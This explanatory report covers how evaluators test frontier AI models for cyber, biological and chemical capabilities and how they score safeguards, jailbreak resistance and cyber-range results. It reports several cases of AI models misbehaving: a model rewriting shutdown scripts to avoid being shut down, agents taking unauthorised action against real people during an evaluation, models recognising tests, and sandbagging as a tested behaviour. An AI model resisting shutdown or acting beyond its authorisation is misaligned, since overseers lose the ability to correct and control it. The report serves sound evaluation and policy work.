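# Tracking dangerous capabilities and safeguards across frontier AI models

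## What is tracked, and why one model at a time is not enough

Tracking dangerous capabilities means testing many artificial intelligence (AI) models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Testers also check how hard it is to get past the safeguards that developers build in to stop each model from giving that help. Companies, government institutes and independent research groups do this work. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 leading systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

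### The vocabulary

A model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data. The models discussed here are general-purpose, meaning they can write, answer questions, program and operate software tools. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general tests. A chatbot that led the world three years ago is therefore no longer a frontier model, even if it is still useful.

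A dangerous capability is an ability that could help someone cause mass harm. It is rarely separate from useful skills. For example, a model that can help a medical laboratory work out why a culture did not grow can give the same help to someone who intends harm. Researchers call such abilities dual-use.

A school's homework chatbot can illustrate most of the other terms. Suppose the school does not want the chatbot to write pupils' essays. Anything the school or the developer does to prevent that is a safeguard, such as training the model to decline, filtering its answers, or suspending accounts. If the chatbot turns down a pupil's request for a finished essay, that is a refusal. If the pupil then gets the essay by posing as a teacher who needs a sample answer, the pupil has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block.

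An open-weight model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are public, so anyone can download, run and alter it. A pupil who runs one on a laptop at home is not subject to the school's filter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that safeguards on such models are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall a model after release. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with other resources. If the pupil scores 70 on an essay with the chatbot and would have scored 65 with a library and a search engine, the uplift is five marks.

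Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage at almost everything. Nobody has built one. The term comes up in this field because researchers measure capabilities now partly to get a warning while people can still act on it.

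### Why cyber offence, biology and chemistry

Bengio and colleagues describe AI-enabled scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, though systematic figures on how common they are remain scarce. Trackers of dangerous capabilities concentrate instead on cyber offence, biology and chemistry, mainly because the worst case is so much larger. A pathogen can spread, and a single flaw in widely used software exposes every machine that runs it. A shortage of expertise has also held people back in these domains, and language models readily supply expertise. The AI Security Institute concluded from its own chemistry and biology tests that some of the barriers confining risky research to trained specialists are eroding.

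The evidence is stronger for cyber than for the other two. Most of a cyberattack happens on computers, so a model can carry out parts of it directly. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

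Biological and chemical weapons also require materials, equipment and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to assess how much of a barrier these requirements are. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This uncertainty made the domain a higher priority and is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than a demonstration that novices can make the weapons with a model's help.

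Some trackers also cover loss of control, which can happen without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The AI Security Institute tests for abilities a system would need to reach that point, such as copying itself to other computers or deliberately underperforming in a test (sandbagging). At the end of 2025, the institute had no evidence of models attempting either spontaneously.

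Events in 2026 made the concern less hypothetical. The AI Security Institute disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This falls well short of the scenario that Bengio and colleagues describe. But the agents used a cyber capability in ways nobody had asked for, so the misuse domains and loss of control are less separate than they appear on a list.

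### What a model can do, what it will do, and what harm follows

A model's ability, its behaviour when somebody asks for help, and the harm that results are separate, and measuring one gives little information about the others. Some invented numbers illustrate why evaluators measure ability and behaviour separately.

Suppose that, with safeguards off, model A correctly answers 90% of a set of hard questions whose answers would help an attacker, and model B correctly answers 60%. With safeguards on, A refuses 95% of the questions and B refuses 20%. Assume that each model refuses the questions it could answer as often as those it could not. A person who asks without using a jailbreak then gets a correct answer from A 4.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.05) and from B 48% of the time (0.60 × 0.80), so B is clearly worse for casual misuse. If somebody finds jailbreaks that defeat every refusal in both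 models, the rates return to 90% and 60%, and A becomes the worse model.

A tester who saw only the 4.5% figure could not tell model A from a weak model with no safeguards. Unlike the weak model, which needs no attention, model A needs a great deal because its safety depends entirely on its safeguards holding.

Evaluators therefore want the safeguards off when they measure capability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guardrails on a commercial product can hide what the model can do, and that query limits can leave too few answers for a statistically sound result. A developer can remove these guardrails by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the trained refusals, and by switching off the classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. Access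 to the model's written reasoning also helps evaluators, because it may show whether the model failed at a task or declined it.

To test safeguards, evaluators instead leave them on and attack them, then measure how often the attacks succeed or how much effort it takes to succeed.

Both measurements are several steps removed from actual harm. For harm to occur, someone has to want to cause it, get a usable answer, follow it correctly, obtain whatever else the plan requires and overcome the target's defences. A model makes some of these conditions more likely and leaves others unchanged. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The AI Security Institute gives a similar warning about its own results.

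Uplift studies come closest to linking a model's capabilities to real-world harm. Researchers give one group of people a model and another group, for example, only the internet, then compare how well they do at a task. But even a large uplift on a harmless stand-in task does not show that a real attack would succeed, and nobody is going to test that by carrying one out. Most published numbers in this field measure capabilities or safeguards, and drawing conclusions about harm from them takes a further argument, which may or may not be sound.

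### Who does the testing

Developers know the most about their models because they hold the weights, the training records and versions that the public never uses. They also have the most to lose from an alarming result. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, because a company judges whether its own product is too risky to release while competing on capability, speed and market position, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. This conflict does not make developers' figures wrong, but outsiders seldom have enough detail to check them.

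How much an outsider can check depends on their access to the model, which Charnock and colleagues sort into three grades. Black-box access means asking the model questions and reading its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further.

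Evaluators also get varying amounts of time with a model before release, from none to more than 20 working days. The UK institute and the independent evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Companies have reason to be cautious about giving access, because attackers would want to steal a helpful-only model held by an evaluator, or the evaluator's knowledge of where the classifiers are weak. Charnock and colleagues think the methods other industries use to protect secrets from auditors can probably contain this risk.

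Government institutes often get more access to models than ordinary users do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the UK institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and its staff can test in classified settings. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

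Governments have their own interests, chiefly national security. NIST also lists a clear understanding of the state of international AI competition among the purposes of CAISI's agreements. As a result, much of what these institutes learn stays private. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute's staff acknowledged that they had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. A 2026 US executive order goes further and sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check.

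Outside testers can also lose access for political reasons. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a September Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. The White House wanted to ensure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration dropped the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode coincided with new model launches at both companies, when outside testing is most useful.

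Independent groups, such as non-profits, universities and specialist firms, have the fewest reasons to overpraise a model or withhold findings about it, but they usually have the least access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users get, while a few received early or privileged access. Those few depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess, and sometimes on their money. They tend to work under confidential contracts, and developers can influence what they test, when they test it and what they publish. Because the evaluators with the most access are seldom the freest to report what they find, it matters which kind of evaluator produced a result.

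### Why many models

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's behaviour and risks. Comparing models by their system cards mostly doesn't work. Brundage and colleagues found that the cards vary substantially in how they describe outside testing and often leave out the method. If one company reports 80% on its own cyber tasks and another reports 60% on different ones, the second model may well be more capable. To rank models, somebody has to give many of them the same tests, as Concordia AI does on its monitoring platform and the AI Security Institute did for its trends report.

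A single report also doesn't show change over time. Brundage and colleagues describe current outside assessments as one-off "snapshots" and add that companies often update their systems without giving evaluators access again. A score of 50% on beginners' cyber tasks is hard to interpret on its own. It is more informative alongside the institute's finding that leading models scored just over 10% on such tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025.

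Someone whom one model refuses to help can try another, so what a determined person can get depends on the least restrictive capable model they can access, and hardly at all on the average strength of safeguards across the industry. The AI Security Institute found that safeguards vary in strength between models and that every system it tested had vulnerabilities.

Nobody can therefore assess the risk from a model without knowing what else is available. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for what a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. In the earlier example of models A and B, if anyone can jailbreak B, A's safeguards add protection only on questions that A can answer and B cannot, which might be as few as 30 in every 100. If B's next version also reaches 90%, A's safeguards may add almost no protection, even though A's developer has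 changed nothing.

Marginal risk is a sound idea, but developers can also use it as an excuse. Any developer can say, perhaps truthfully, that a rival's model already answers most of these questions and that its own release adds little. If every developer reasons this way, the help available to an attacker grows through a series of small, defensible steps, and an evaluator who looks at one release at a time will see only a small increase.

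## How dangerous capabilities are tested and scored across many models

To detect a series of small increases like that, evaluators need scores that are comparable across models. Each score takes several steps to produce, and a choice at any step can change it by more than the difference between two rival models' scores.

### One model, from scenario to first score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model, Heron, could help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. Heron and its scores are invented, but developers and government testers do follow the steps described here.

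Testing begins with a threat scenario, a description of how someone might cause severe harm and where a model could help them. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, companies write these scenarios with specialists, who draw on past cases and on what they expect new models to be able to do. The specialists look for bottlenecks, the steps where people without a model tend to get stuck. For Heron, they choose troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. A mistake at this stage makes all the later results unreliable. The Forum gives the example of testing whether a model can devise new biological threats. A model could fail that test and still help an attacker in a way nobody thought to check.

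The evaluators then write the tasks. Heron gets 100 questions, each describing an experiment that went wrong and asking for the likely cause. Good tasks are easy to score, require a clearly defined capability and have a known difficulty, according to *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a guide from the AI security company Irregular. Difficulty matters because a test can no longer distinguish between leading models once they all score close to 100%. The AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for biology and a similar set for chemistry, hard enough that people with PhDs in the subject earn less than half the marks.

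The next step is elicitation, which means choosing the tools, prompts, computing budget and settings that will bring out Heron's best performance. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages, without changing the model itself. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to reach a 25% success rate.

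Differences in elicitation can reverse the ranking of two models. On a public software-engineering test, the institute found that new models with a basic scaffold had historically scored below the previous generation with the best scaffold available. If a tester gives the old model good tools and the new one poor tools, the new model can appear less capable.

Testers have no natural point at which to stop improving the setup. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort and skill of the attackers in the scenario, then adding a margin because people keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release. This can work for one model, but someone testing 50 can't spend two weeks on each, so the practical option is to give them all the same setup. That keeps the comparison consistent, but it favours models that happen to suit the setup and probably underestimates what most of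 the models can do.

### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

On its first run, Heron answers 33 of the 100 questions correctly, while human experts average 45 on the same set. But the transcripts show Heron declined to answer 30 of the questions. The developer repeats the test on a version without trained refusals, and the score rises to 51. With better tools, it reaches 57. If the developer had stopped after the first run, it would have wrongly concluded that Heron was less capable than the experts.

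The Frontier Model Forum argues that even attackers with few resources can get past those refusals, either with a jailbreak or by giving the model some basic further training. On this view, the lower score is unrealistic even though ordinary users will meet the refusals too. Some developers therefore remove the refusals and may also train the test version further in the capability that worries them. The Forum accepts that its argument would weaken if safeguards became much harder to defeat.

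Most outside testers have only the same access as ordinary users, so a tracker that compares many models can rank a weaker model that answers everything above a more capable one that often refuses.

Testers can reduce the problem by varying the safeguards and reading the logs. For its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI tested an open-weight model with and without additional guardrails. It also checked the logs for refusals, signs that the model had recognised a test, and shortcuts such as searching for the answers. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without the guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because models often recognised in this test that they were being tested.

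### Running, grading and the human baseline

A model can give different answers to the same question, so the evaluators put each question to Heron ten times, as the AI Security Institute does for most of its tasks. A question that Heron gets right three times out of ten counts as 0.3. The final score is the average of these success rates, here 57%. Its uncertainty depends on how much the rates vary from question to question:

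standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the success rates and n is the number of questions. With 100 questions and an s of 0.40, the standard error is 0.40 / √100 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. This test therefore gives no good reason to rank Heron below a rival that scores 60%. Using four times as many questions would halve the standard error, but asking each question 100 times instead of ten would reduce it only a little, because much of the uncertainty comes from which questions the evaluators happened to write.

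Grading is simple when a task has one right answer. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common type of cyber test, the model has to find a short piece of hidden text, and a program checks whether it did. Open-ended answers require judgement, and there can be many of them. A test with 100 questions and ten attempts at each produces 1,000 answers to mark for every model. Evaluators usually use other language models to grade these answers. For laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment, the AI Security Institute uses two grading models and a ten-point scale. A score below five means the protocol lacks something essential and would not work. The institute has tested selected protocols in a real laboratory to check the scale, and says that validating its automatic graders is still a significant focus.

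The last step is to compare Heron with people. The AI Security Institute had PhD holders and professionals with equivalent experience answer its questions, and they scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Such a baseline depends heavily on the test conditions. The Frontier Model Forum lists several, including how much time participants have, whether they can look things up, what they earn for doing well, and whether their expertise fits the risk. Specialists who answer from memory in a hurry will score lower, so the model will look better by comparison.

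Heron scored 57%, which is three standard errors above the expert average of 45% if we treat the expert figure as exact. Its developer therefore has to add safeguards as a precaution or run a more realistic test. If Heron had scored well below the experts, the developer could have taken that as evidence that the bottleneck was still in place. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this inference assumes a model becomes dangerous only when its help approaches expert level.

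### What each type of test can cover

Heron's troubleshooting questions are one of four common types of test. The ratings in this table are rough.

| Type of test | What happens | Cost | Realism | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | The model answers factual or technical questions | Low | Low | Dozens |
| Troubleshooting tasks | The model diagnoses a failed experiment from text or photographs | Low to moderate; experts write the tasks and set the baseline | Moderate | Dozens, once the tasks exist |
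| Simulated computer networks | The model works through a mock target over many steps | High to build, moderate to run | Fairly high | A few dozen at most |
| Trials with human participants | People attempt a task with or without a model | Very high | Highest | One or a few |

Question sets are cheap because software can run and mark them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' testing practices, lists multiple-choice questions used as part of an early-warning system. It also lists TroubleshootingBench, which focuses on errors that people learn about from laboratory experience. These errors are harder to look up, so a good score is better evidence that a model could give practical help.

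In a cyber range, or simulated network, a model must carry out long sequences of actions without help, so knowing individual techniques is not enough. One of the AI Security Institute's ranges contains nine flags that together make up a multi-step attack. The institute published results for the first three flags separately, so a model gets credit for completing part of the attack. This partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but it is a weaker result than completing the whole attack.

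Tests that take more resources to run tend to cover fewer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, had reports on 78 model releases by November 2026. It showed results for 54 models on jailbreak tests in biology and chemistry, but for only 20 on a test of how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

Only trials with human participants measure uplift directly. In one, the AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. The success rate was higher by a smaller factor, which depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If, hypothetically, 20% of that group had succeeded, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success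 rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. The institute's confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.8 to 7.9, would correspond to success rates from 41% to 66%.

Trials like this take a long time, and developers may release stronger models before the results are in. Companies therefore often start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if they need to. In the sequence the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer first checks whether the new model scores below an older one it already considers safe. If it does not, the developer tests for specific bottlenecks, as with Heron. If the model clears every known bottleneck, the developer then simulates large parts of the threat scenario, often with human participants.

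This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it means comparisons across dozens of models rely mostly on the least realistic tests. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that bottleneck tests usually cover one model at a time, while an attacker could combine a model good at ideas with another good at details.

### Concordia's scores and the Risk Pareto Frontier

Running ten tests on 50 models produces 500 results, and few readers will look at them all. Concordia AI condenses such results on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which launched in 2025 with models from 15 leading developers. The platform covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

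In each domain, a model receives a Capability Score and a Safety Score. The Capability Score summarises tests of what the model can do, such as exploiting software flaws in an exercise or troubleshooting a protocol. The Safety Score summarises tests of how the model behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful questions and how well it resists known jailbreaks. The Risk Index combines the two scores, rising with capability and falling with safety.

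The index helps identify models that deserve attention, but it doesn't show why they do. It rises when a developer releases a more capable model with equally strong safeguards, and also when the new model is no more capable but has weaker safeguards. In the second case, the developer can repair the safeguards. In the first, it may have nothing to repair and face a harder decision about release. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that risk indices had risen severalfold. Readers need to see the two scores separately to interpret such a rise. The platform had also moved to version 2.0 in July, so anyone comparing old and new figures should check that the tests are the same.

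A flat index can also mislead. If a model's capability and safety both rise and the changes cancel out, the index stays the same even though the model now depends more on its safeguards.

The Risk Pareto Frontier avoids some of this by keeping the two scores apart. A Pareto frontier normally picks out the best available trade-offs, such as the cars for which no other car is both cheaper and faster. Concordia's version picks out the worrying ones. A model is on it if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Three made-up models show how it works:

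| Made-up model | Capability Score | Safety Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80 | 90 | Yes |
| Birch | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Cedar | 50 | 70 | No |

Alder is on the frontier because no other model is more capable. Birch is on it because the only more capable model, Alder, is also safer. Cedar is not on it because Birch is both more capable and less safe.

Being on the frontier is therefore a weak sign of danger. Leaving ties aside, the frontier always includes the most capable model, however good its safeguards, and the least safe model, even if it can do almost nothing. Membership also depends on which other models are compared. If Birch's developer withdrew it, Cedar would join the frontier without having changed.

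### Best-so-far lines

The AI Security Institute leaves safeguards out of its capability charts and plots the highest score any tested model has reached by each date. Suppose five models, in order of release, score 20%, 45%, 30%, 40% and 60% on a test. The plotted values would be 20%, 45%, 45%, 45% and 60%. The line can never fall, so it doesn't show that the third and fourth models scored lower than the second. It ends at 60%, while the average of the five scores is 39%.

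This summary is right for some purposes, because an attacker who can choose any model will not pick an average one. But the institute tests some models before the public can use them and does not label the models in its charts, so a reader can't tell who had access to the leading model or how well its safeguards worked. The institute also plots each model at its original release date, even where it tested a later version, so some older models may look better than they were at launch. This would make progress since then look slower.

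The institute often reports how far a model is above or below the experts in relative terms, so the same score looks more impressive in a field where the experts scored lower. Its best biology result is about 60% above the expert score of 38%, or roughly 61% of the available marks. In chemistry, where experts scored 48%, a model that earned 61% would be only 27% above them.

### Task length

Scores on different tests have no common unit, and every test eventually becomes too easy. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) addresses both problems by measuring the length of task a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. The model itself may take much more or less time. Evaluators assemble tasks that range from minutes to many hours, run the model on them and find the length at which it succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. For example,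 a hypothetical model that completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 15% of day-long tasks has a 50% time horizon of two hours.

A figure in hours is easier to connect with a threat than a percentage. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* (miclchen) reports that METR found a horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from late 2025. METR's safety case for the model relied mainly on the gap between this horizon and the one the model would need to do AI research on its own or to spread copies of itself out of human control. This kind of argument weakens as horizons grow, and it fails sooner than the measurement suggests if poor elicitation has made the measured horizon too short.

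The 50% mark also leaves out a lot. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry freely, but not for one who needs several steps in a row to succeed. With a 50% chance at each of five independent stages, the chance of completing all five at the first attempt is about 3%. Two models with the same two-hour horizon can also have very different skills, since one may do well on cyber tasks and badly on ordinary programming while the other does the reverse.

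The human times are uncertain as well. For its own version of the measure, which covers only cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute used experts' estimates of how long each task would take. If the experts overestimate every task by 50%, the model's horizon will be 50% too long. A constant percentage error would not affect the growth rate, but overestimating long tasks by a larger percentage than short ones would.

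## How fast cyber-offence capability has grown

The tasks used to measure growth in cyber-offence capability vary widely, and a model can do well on one kind while failing completely at another.

### What each kind of test requires

The easiest tests are knowledge questions, such as how a common class of software flaw works. A model that answers all of them correctly is about as useful to an attacker as a good textbook and a tutor, but attackers still have to carry out the attack themselves.

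In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model does the work itself, but on a small, self-contained target. The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades these tasks by the experience a person would need. Apprentice-level tasks suit someone with less than a year in the field, while expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years. A model that reliably solved apprentice-level tasks could stand in for a junior member of a hacking team. One that reliably solved expert-level tasks would supply a rare skill that criminals would otherwise have to recruit someone for. However, the exercises have weaknesses built in, and a real target may not have a usable one.

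Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out many such actions in sequence. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, starting with the attacker already inside. A model with a 95% chance of success at each step and no second tries would finish only about 19% of its runs (0.95^32). A model that completes ranges must therefore be extremely reliable or good at recovering from mistakes. Someone could direct such a model at a weakly defended network and let it carry out the attack without further help.

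Some testers use real products instead of simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one test suite in which models search real software and hardware for zero-days, which are flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. Finding one is immediately useful to an attacker or to a maker who wants to fix it.

### The trend up to the end of 2025

According to AISI's December 2025 trends report, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from about 9% in late 2023 to 50%. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task, a milestone that a single success would meet. In one of AISI's cyber ranges, models still did poorly on all but the easiest of the early stages.

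The 50% time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months. A doubling time of d months converts to yearly growth as follows:

growth per year = 2^(12/d)

With d = 8, this is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Over the two and a half years, the factor is about 13, which turns five minutes into a little over an hour. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter.

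Some developers saw faster gains on their own tests. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI reported that its capture-the-flag score rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Part of that increase may be because GPT-5 is a general model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was built for programming.

### Growth since then

Growth has sped up. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The new estimate implies growth by a factor of 5.9 a year, compared with 2.8 under the earlier one.

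The two estimates are not perfectly comparable. The chart in the trends report starts in early 2023, while the newer figure covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) appeared. AISI also now requires an 80% success rate, but that doesn't explain the change, because its earlier estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's results on ordinary software tasks give a similar estimate of 4.2 months.

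Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, far exceeded both trends, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed within weeks. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Six months of growth would raise that to roughly 27 minutes at the slower rate and 39 at the faster one. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

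That result is also beyond what AISI's tasks can reliably measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and a model that never fails at the longest tasks has no measurable limit. Without a token cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon, so AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, which understates what the models can do. Even with the cap, the estimates for the newest models depend on those six long tasks, and AISI has timed people on few of them.

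For models this capable, the ranges are more informative. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, and became the first model to finish The Last Ones. The table lists AISI's published range results for 2026.

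| Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

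The first GPT-5.5 figure comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and the second from AISI's later post. Ten runs are too few to distinguish a model that finishes two from one that finishes three, and even the rise from three to six could be chance. The newer Mythos Preview is more clearly an advance because it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. This improvement came without a new release, so a tracker that tests each model only at launch would have missed it.

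The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyber skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming, rather than mainly from special training in hacking. If that is right, cyber capability will probably keep growing as long as models get better at ordinary software work, whether or not developers want it to.

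### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier ranges, left no weak route for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive said he had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

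GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was the fastest run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs show that the result wasn't luck, but they don't prove that the model never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in 20.

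AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This may matter more than the run count, because a network with no known weaknesses should stop a model that only reuses known techniques but might not stop one that can do research.

The test conditions limit what this result shows about whether anyone could now hack a company for $168. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public doesn't have access to this performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as intruders already inside the network. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in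 but also less to search through. The next version will test breaking in from outside and moving around inside separately.

Range results can also make progress look more sudden than it is. In the earlier 32-step example, raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99% would raise the share of completed runs from 3% to 72%. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished. Irregular compared the same two models on real software and hardware and found a large but less dramatic difference:

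| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's difficulty labels don't seem to match how hard the challenges are for models, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The bottom row is more useful because it shows that at least one test can still measure further improvement, while others no longer can. For example, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the public ExploitBench test, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

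Cyber-offence capability is clearly growing, but the published tests aren't enough to estimate a doubling time for the second half of 2026. AISI's timed tasks are too short, and it can't say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year, and Thesis9 reports that the institute sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

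For most of 2026, there was no comparable growth in real attacks. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a similar rise in attacks. Epoch AI recounts that sceptics had made much the same point about individual models, noting that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The absence of visible harm is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about capability, because the public got GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on and because victims may not discover an intrusion for months.

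On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had hit organisations in several sectors with agent software originally designed for authorised security testing. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The attackers often ran these tools on cheap open-weight models or on commercial models through illegally resold access.

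AI made these attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools didn't let attackers do anything they typically couldn't have done without them. The attacks are therefore far less sophisticated than what GPT-6.2 Astra did in Zero Energy. The report also doesn't establish that the total number of attacks has risen, since some attackers may simply have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

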